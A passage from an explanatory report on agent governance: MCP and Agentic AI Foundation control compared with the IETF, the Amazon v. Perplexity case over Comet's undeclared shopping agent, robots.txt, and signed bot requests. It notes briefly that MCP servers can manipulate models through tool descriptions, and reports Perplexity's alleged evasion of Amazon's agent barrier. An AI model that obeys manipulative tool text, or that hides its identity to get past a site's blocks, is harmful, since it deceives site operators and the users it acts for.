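Those eight companies also lead the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the Linux Foundation fund to which Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025. They are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. As a platinum member, each has a seat on the governing board and another on the technical committee, and the charter does not allow a ninth platinum member. The AAIF's December 2025 price list set platinum dues at $350,000 for companies already in the Linux Foundation and gold dues at $200,000. Gold members share one board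 seat, and the two lower tiers, silver and associate, have none.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members in October 2026, including a bank, a large philanthropy and several universities. Eight of them hold eight of the nine board seats. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed the foundation's original projects, and for its first three years each can veto charter amendments, new policies, additional projects and any increase in the platinum cap.

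The veto applies only to the foundation, and the maintainers still control the text of MCP. In practice the two overlap, since an MCP lead maintainer chairs the technical committee and a core maintainer co-chairs it. When A2A joined the AAIF in August 2026, its announcement included a promise of protection from "single-vendor constraints". No company can run the foundation alone, but any one of three companies can currently block a change to its charter.

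### The comparison with the IETF

Bucknall and colleagues apply DeNardis's question of who sets technical standards, and how, to MCP. They compare MCP and the AAIF with the IETF, which has no formal membership. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", often judged by how loudly people hum for or against a proposal. A nominating committee of ten randomly drawn members, who serve for a year, appoints most of the IETF's senior leaders. Participants can qualify for the draw by attending three of the last five meetings.

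| | IETF | MCP | AAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders | Ten randomly drawn participants | Lead maintainers approve or appoint core maintainers | Each platinum member appoints one board member; gold members share one |
| How long they serve | Mostly two-year terms | Lead maintainers for life; core maintainers without a term limit | The same eight companies have held the platinum seats since launch |
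| How the community can remove them | 20 participants can petition for a randomly drawn recall committee, which decides by a three-quarters majority | No route | No route |

Power is also concentrated in the IETF. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, although everyone officially participates as an individual. The most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019, and critics say the IETF's confrontational culture keeps out non-profit organisations. Bucknall and colleagues, who report these problems, do not recommend copying the IETF, but they point out that its participants can remove a leader whose decisions they oppose. The Model Context Protocol's contributor rules allow removal for misconduct or prolonged inactivity, but contributors cannot vote out a lead maintainer over the direction of the protocol.

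A comparison within the Linux Foundation is stronger because the organisations are more alike. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after much of the software that runs cloud services, gives its silver members up to three board seats, as does the foundation for PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models. Neither caps its platinum membership. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer with no fixed term, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. The AAIF's founders could have followed either model but chose tighter control.

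### The case for central control

One defence of this arrangement is that a fast-growing protocol needs a small group to keep it coherent. The July 2026 release partly supports this. The maintainers removed sessions, which broke software that depended on them, and had official kits in four programming languages ready the same day. OSI's designers, by contrast, spent years working out compromises between national delegations.

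Bucknall and colleagues reply that almost nothing in the rules makes the concentration of power temporary. Only the AAIF's three-year veto has an end date, and only lead maintainers can propose amendments to MCP's governance. The paper concludes that two people alone can decide to share power. That is slightly overstated, because an amendment also needs approval from the Linux Foundation's project company and two thirds of the core maintainers. The two lead maintainers can, however, block any amendment by not proposing it.

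Another defence is that unhappy contributors can leave, because MCP's licence lets anyone copy the project and develop it separately. This is much like Post's argument that people can choose between competing designs. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival is unrealistic at MCP's current scale, partly because the companies that might back one already support MCP through the AAIF. They also argue that people other than contributors have an interest in how MCP develops. Someone whose bank uses MCP for customer accounts may never have heard of it, and cannot leave by copying its code.

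Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that central control might also be good for security, because a small group can impose safeguards that a larger one would delay. To weigh this, they use three kinds of legitimacy from political science: input (whether the people affected have a say), throughput (whether decisions are made openly and accountably), and output (whether the decisions serve the people affected). MCP's open proposals help with input legitimacy, but the AAIF's platinum cap and restricted board may reduce it. Public development helps with throughput legitimacy, but the lack of any way to hold leaders to account harms it. Bucknall and colleagues do not judge MCP's output legitimacy, but they warn that an unaccountable process can discredit even good decisions.

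MCP's security record so far does not show whether accountability makes a protocol safer. The maintainers recommended a better registration method within eight months of introducing the first, but they left the safety of local servers to other developers. The IETF's accountability has not made its secure protocols spread quickly either. DNSSEC, which lets computers verify answers from the domain name system, dates from 2005 and still has single-digit percentage adoption. The stronger argument for accountability is that people who bear the risks of a protocol should have some control over those who write it, whether or not this makes the protocol safer.

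The AAIF's leaders say that outsiders already have a voice. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) pointed out that anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings and that members of every tier can join its seven working groups, one of which covers identity and trust. Nalley, an Amazon Web Services executive who chairs the governing board, also cited the gold members' seat as a commitment to "inclusive, community-driven governance". The working groups give smaller members a chance to shape proposals, but the board and the technical committee decide on them. Bucknall and colleagues worry that a lead maintainer could favour an employer's products or refuse a security feature the employer did not want, though they do not accuse anyone of abusing this power.

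### What might move MCP's users

The specification's safeguards help only if developers adopt them, no matter who controls it. For years, websites used HTTPS mostly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues cite three changes that spread it further: free certificates, browser warnings and a US government mandate.

They suggest an MCP counterpart to each. Free tools could scan and certify servers automatically. The official software kits could warn users by default when an agent connects to an uncertified server. Large companies or government agencies could insist on certification for critical servers. The default warning looks easiest, because the maintainers already control the kits that most developers use. But these measures can spread only existing safeguards, and many that MCP needs have not been designed yet. For example, there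 is no reliable technical defence against a server that describes its tools in a way that manipulates the model.

No government has yet done for MCP what the US did for HTTPS. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for public comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also scheduled listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors.

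The concept paper may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards could work for agents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that none of this is binding, although NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what organisations require of their suppliers. In October 2026, the AAIF listed NIST among its new associate members, who have no vote and no seat on the board.

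## Amazon against Perplexity: must an agent say that it is an agent?

When a browser requests a page from a website, it sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. The sender writes this line and nobody verifies it. Chrome's string contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", which belong to its rivals, because some early websites sent their best pages only to browsers they recognised, and browser makers copied one another's strings to get those pages. An AI agent can also send Chrome's string, and may do so innocently, since an agent that works through a real browser needs pages to display properly. A shop therefore can't reliably tell from the string whether a visitor is a person or an agent.

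Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, arose from this gap. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop inside a user's Amazon account. If the user asks for a kettle, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The user's browser sends every request to Amazon, so the assistant's clicks come from the same computer and account as the user's.

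### From a refusal to an injunction

Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store about a year before it sued. Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray says Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant.

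Amazon then tried a technical barrier. It says in its complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that it put up the barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported Amazon's argument that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

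On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after Amazon had told it to stop, and had sent private user data to its own servers. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data its agents had collected there. It did not give Perplexity the option of continuing if it identified its agent. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, paused the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

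### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under either statute. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their conclusion that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was the person using it. Perplexity's servers sent guidance to the customer's browser but never contacted Amazon's servers, so Perplexity had not accessed them, and the court did not need to decide whether it had permission.

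Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook objected. The appeal judges distinguished that case. Ropes & Gray explain that the earlier court focused on authorisation and more or less assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook. The 2026 panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for using an AI browser.

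The ruling covers only "access" under these statutes, for this assistant, on the evidence then before the court. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The result might also differ for an agent that did the same shopping from its developer's servers, although the shop would receive much the same order. Ropes & Gray therefore advise AI developers to think carefully about which computer contacts the website.

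Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could matter a good deal if it concerns which servers contacted Amazon, because the ruling depended on that.

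Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

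### Amazon's reasons and its customers'

Some of Amazon's reasons are strong. An agent in a logged-in account can see past orders and addresses, and Comet's screenshots may carry that information to Perplexity. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. At Muse's launch, Meta had said that the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon cannot easily check a claim like that from outside, and customers may well call Amazon after a fraudulent order.

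Advertising gives Amazon a second reason to want agents to identify themselves. Sellers pay to show their products to people. If an agent opens forty kettle listings to choose one and Amazon counts it as a person, Amazon will overstate how many shoppers saw the adverts. It can leave agents out of the count only if it can recognise them.

Amazon also wants to decide who may act as an intermediary in its store. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery company deals with the restaurant on its own behalf, whereas Comet's user has an Amazon account and could place the same order by hand.

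Perplexity answers that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in a brief that Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, also signed. EFF argues that large companies too often use the CFAA against newcomers whose tools let people use websites in different ways. The Ninth Circuit was sympathetic and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

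The customer's choice of tool matters more because Amazon has its own tool. In May 2026 it put Alexa for Shopping, an AI assistant, into its search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts. A customer might prefer an agent because it skips the sponsored results. Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue to agents, according to SiliconANGLE.

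Amazon's treatment of bots that identify themselves supports Perplexity's suspicion. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the agent ChatGPT uses to fetch live information from websites. The agent was easy to exclude because OpenAI had given it a recognisable name.

Hendrickson's principle is that agents should operate openly and accept a refusal. Once an agent identifies itself, Amazon can refuse it, so Perplexity had a good commercial reason to keep Comet unidentified. That reason does not excuse evading a barrier, if Amazon's account is right. Security concerns alone would justify conditions, such as an audit or customer confirmation before each purchase, but they don't obviously justify excluding every outside agent. Whether a dominant shop may refuse agents because they compete with its own is a question of competition policy, and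 an anti-hacking statute is poorly suited to answering it.

### The robots.txt file

The rule against ChatGPT-User is in Amazon's robots.txt, a public text file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should not access. Excluding this agent from every page takes two lines, "User-agent: ChatGPT-User" and "Disallow: /". The agent is supposed to read the file, find its name and stay away.

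Amazon has used the file a great deal. In August 2025 it added six AI-related crawlers to the file's block list, including ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). But EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file is not legally binding and that bots can ignore it. In Lessig's terms, it is a social norm in machine-readable form. It works only on agents whose developers choose to identify them and follow the file's rules.

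A site can enforce its file by rejecting any request whose user-agent string contains a listed name. This again stops only bots that identify themselves honestly, because a dishonest bot can change its string, or even use a trusted bot's name to get in.

### How a signed request works

The IETF set up a working group called Web Bot Auth in October 2025 to solve the problem of borrowed names. Its draft protocol, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, lets an agent's operator sign each request cryptographically. Suppose an operator at agent.example sends an agent to look at kettles on shop.example:

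1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on agent.example.
2. The agent prepares its request for the kettle page. It lists what the signature will cover, which must include the name of the site it is visiting and the address where the operator publishes its keys. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
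3. The agent signs all this with the private key and attaches three extra lines to the request. One contains the operator's address, another the list and times, and the third the signature.
4. The shop reads the address, fetches the public key from agent.example and checks that its fingerprint matches. On later visits it can use a saved copy.
5. The shop uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone signed with a different key or changed anything the signature covers.
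6. The shop decides whether to serve the page, limit the agent's visits or turn it away.

An impostor can still write "agent.example" in a request but cannot produce a signature that matches the key published there. But a thief who copied a genuine signature could reuse it. If the signature covers only the name of the site, it works for any page on that site until it expires. The signature in the draft's sample request expires after 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours, and Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. They also recommend, but do not require, that agents sign the specific page and type of request.

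A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. The shop must find out for itself whether agent.example is a reputable company, and an operator with a bad reputation can set up a new address. The signature also doesn't identify the customer or show what the customer authorised. It contains less information than the agent ID Chan and colleagues proposed, partly by design, because a key tied to one person would let websites track that person.

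If Comet used the scheme with Perplexity's private key in every copy of the browser, someone would soon extract the key. Perplexity could avoid this by signing on its servers and sending the signature to the user's browser with the navigation instructions.

### Who signs, who checks and who gets in

The protocol is not yet a standard. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* history, the group was due to send its authentication specification for approval by the end of April 2026, but the draft became an official working-group document only on 1 September. Some operators already sign requests, though of the agents in the AI Agent Index, only ChatGPT Agent did so at the end of 2025. Meunier and Major mention deployments that still use an older form of the protocol.

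A website can check signatures itself or have them checked by a proxy, a service that receives its traffic first. Cloudflare runs such a service for a large share of the web, so its default settings could matter as much as the IETF's text. The IETF's companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card stating who they are, what their agent is for and how often it expects to visit.

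Neither document gives a signer the right to enter a website. Meunier and Major leave admission to "origin policy", which means that each website decides. Amazon could therefore verify Perplexity's signature and use it to block Comet more accurately. The protocol would let Amazon recognise a cooperative agent but would leave open whether Amazon should have to serve it. Perplexity would gain little from signing unless shops offered signed agents something in return, such as fewer bot checks.

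### Contracts and barriers

The dispute fits one half of "code is law" well. HTTP made honest identification optional decades before anyone built a shopping agent, which left Amazon less able to regulate agents than it wanted. Comet's design also helped decide the case. Its requests came from customers' computers, and in that respect a choice of architecture determined how the law applied.

The other half fits less well, because neither company's code settled the matter. Amazon itself says that its August 2025 barrier lasted less than a day. A site can sometimes detect an agent that does not identify itself, since the block on Muse affected some customers even though Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself. Developers can then change the agent, as Perplexity allegedly did.

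The anti-hacking law (the CFAA) did not make the agent identify itself either, which leaves Amazon with contracts. These can be effective. Ropes & Gray point to the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages.

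Contract law may shift the burden to customers, though. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users, since they are now the ones who access Amazon. He worries that people could face legal trouble for ordinary browsing if they had to check every site's terms first. But he also sees why the law might respect a wish Amazon had stated so clearly, and concludes that there is no easy answer.

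To be certain, a site would have to admit only registered visitors, as Harvard's old campus network admitted only registered machines. Signed requests alone cannot provide that certainty, because most requests are unsigned and, as Meunier and Major stress, a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is a bot or is hiding anything. To shut out every unidentified agent, Amazon would have to make its human customers prove that they are human.
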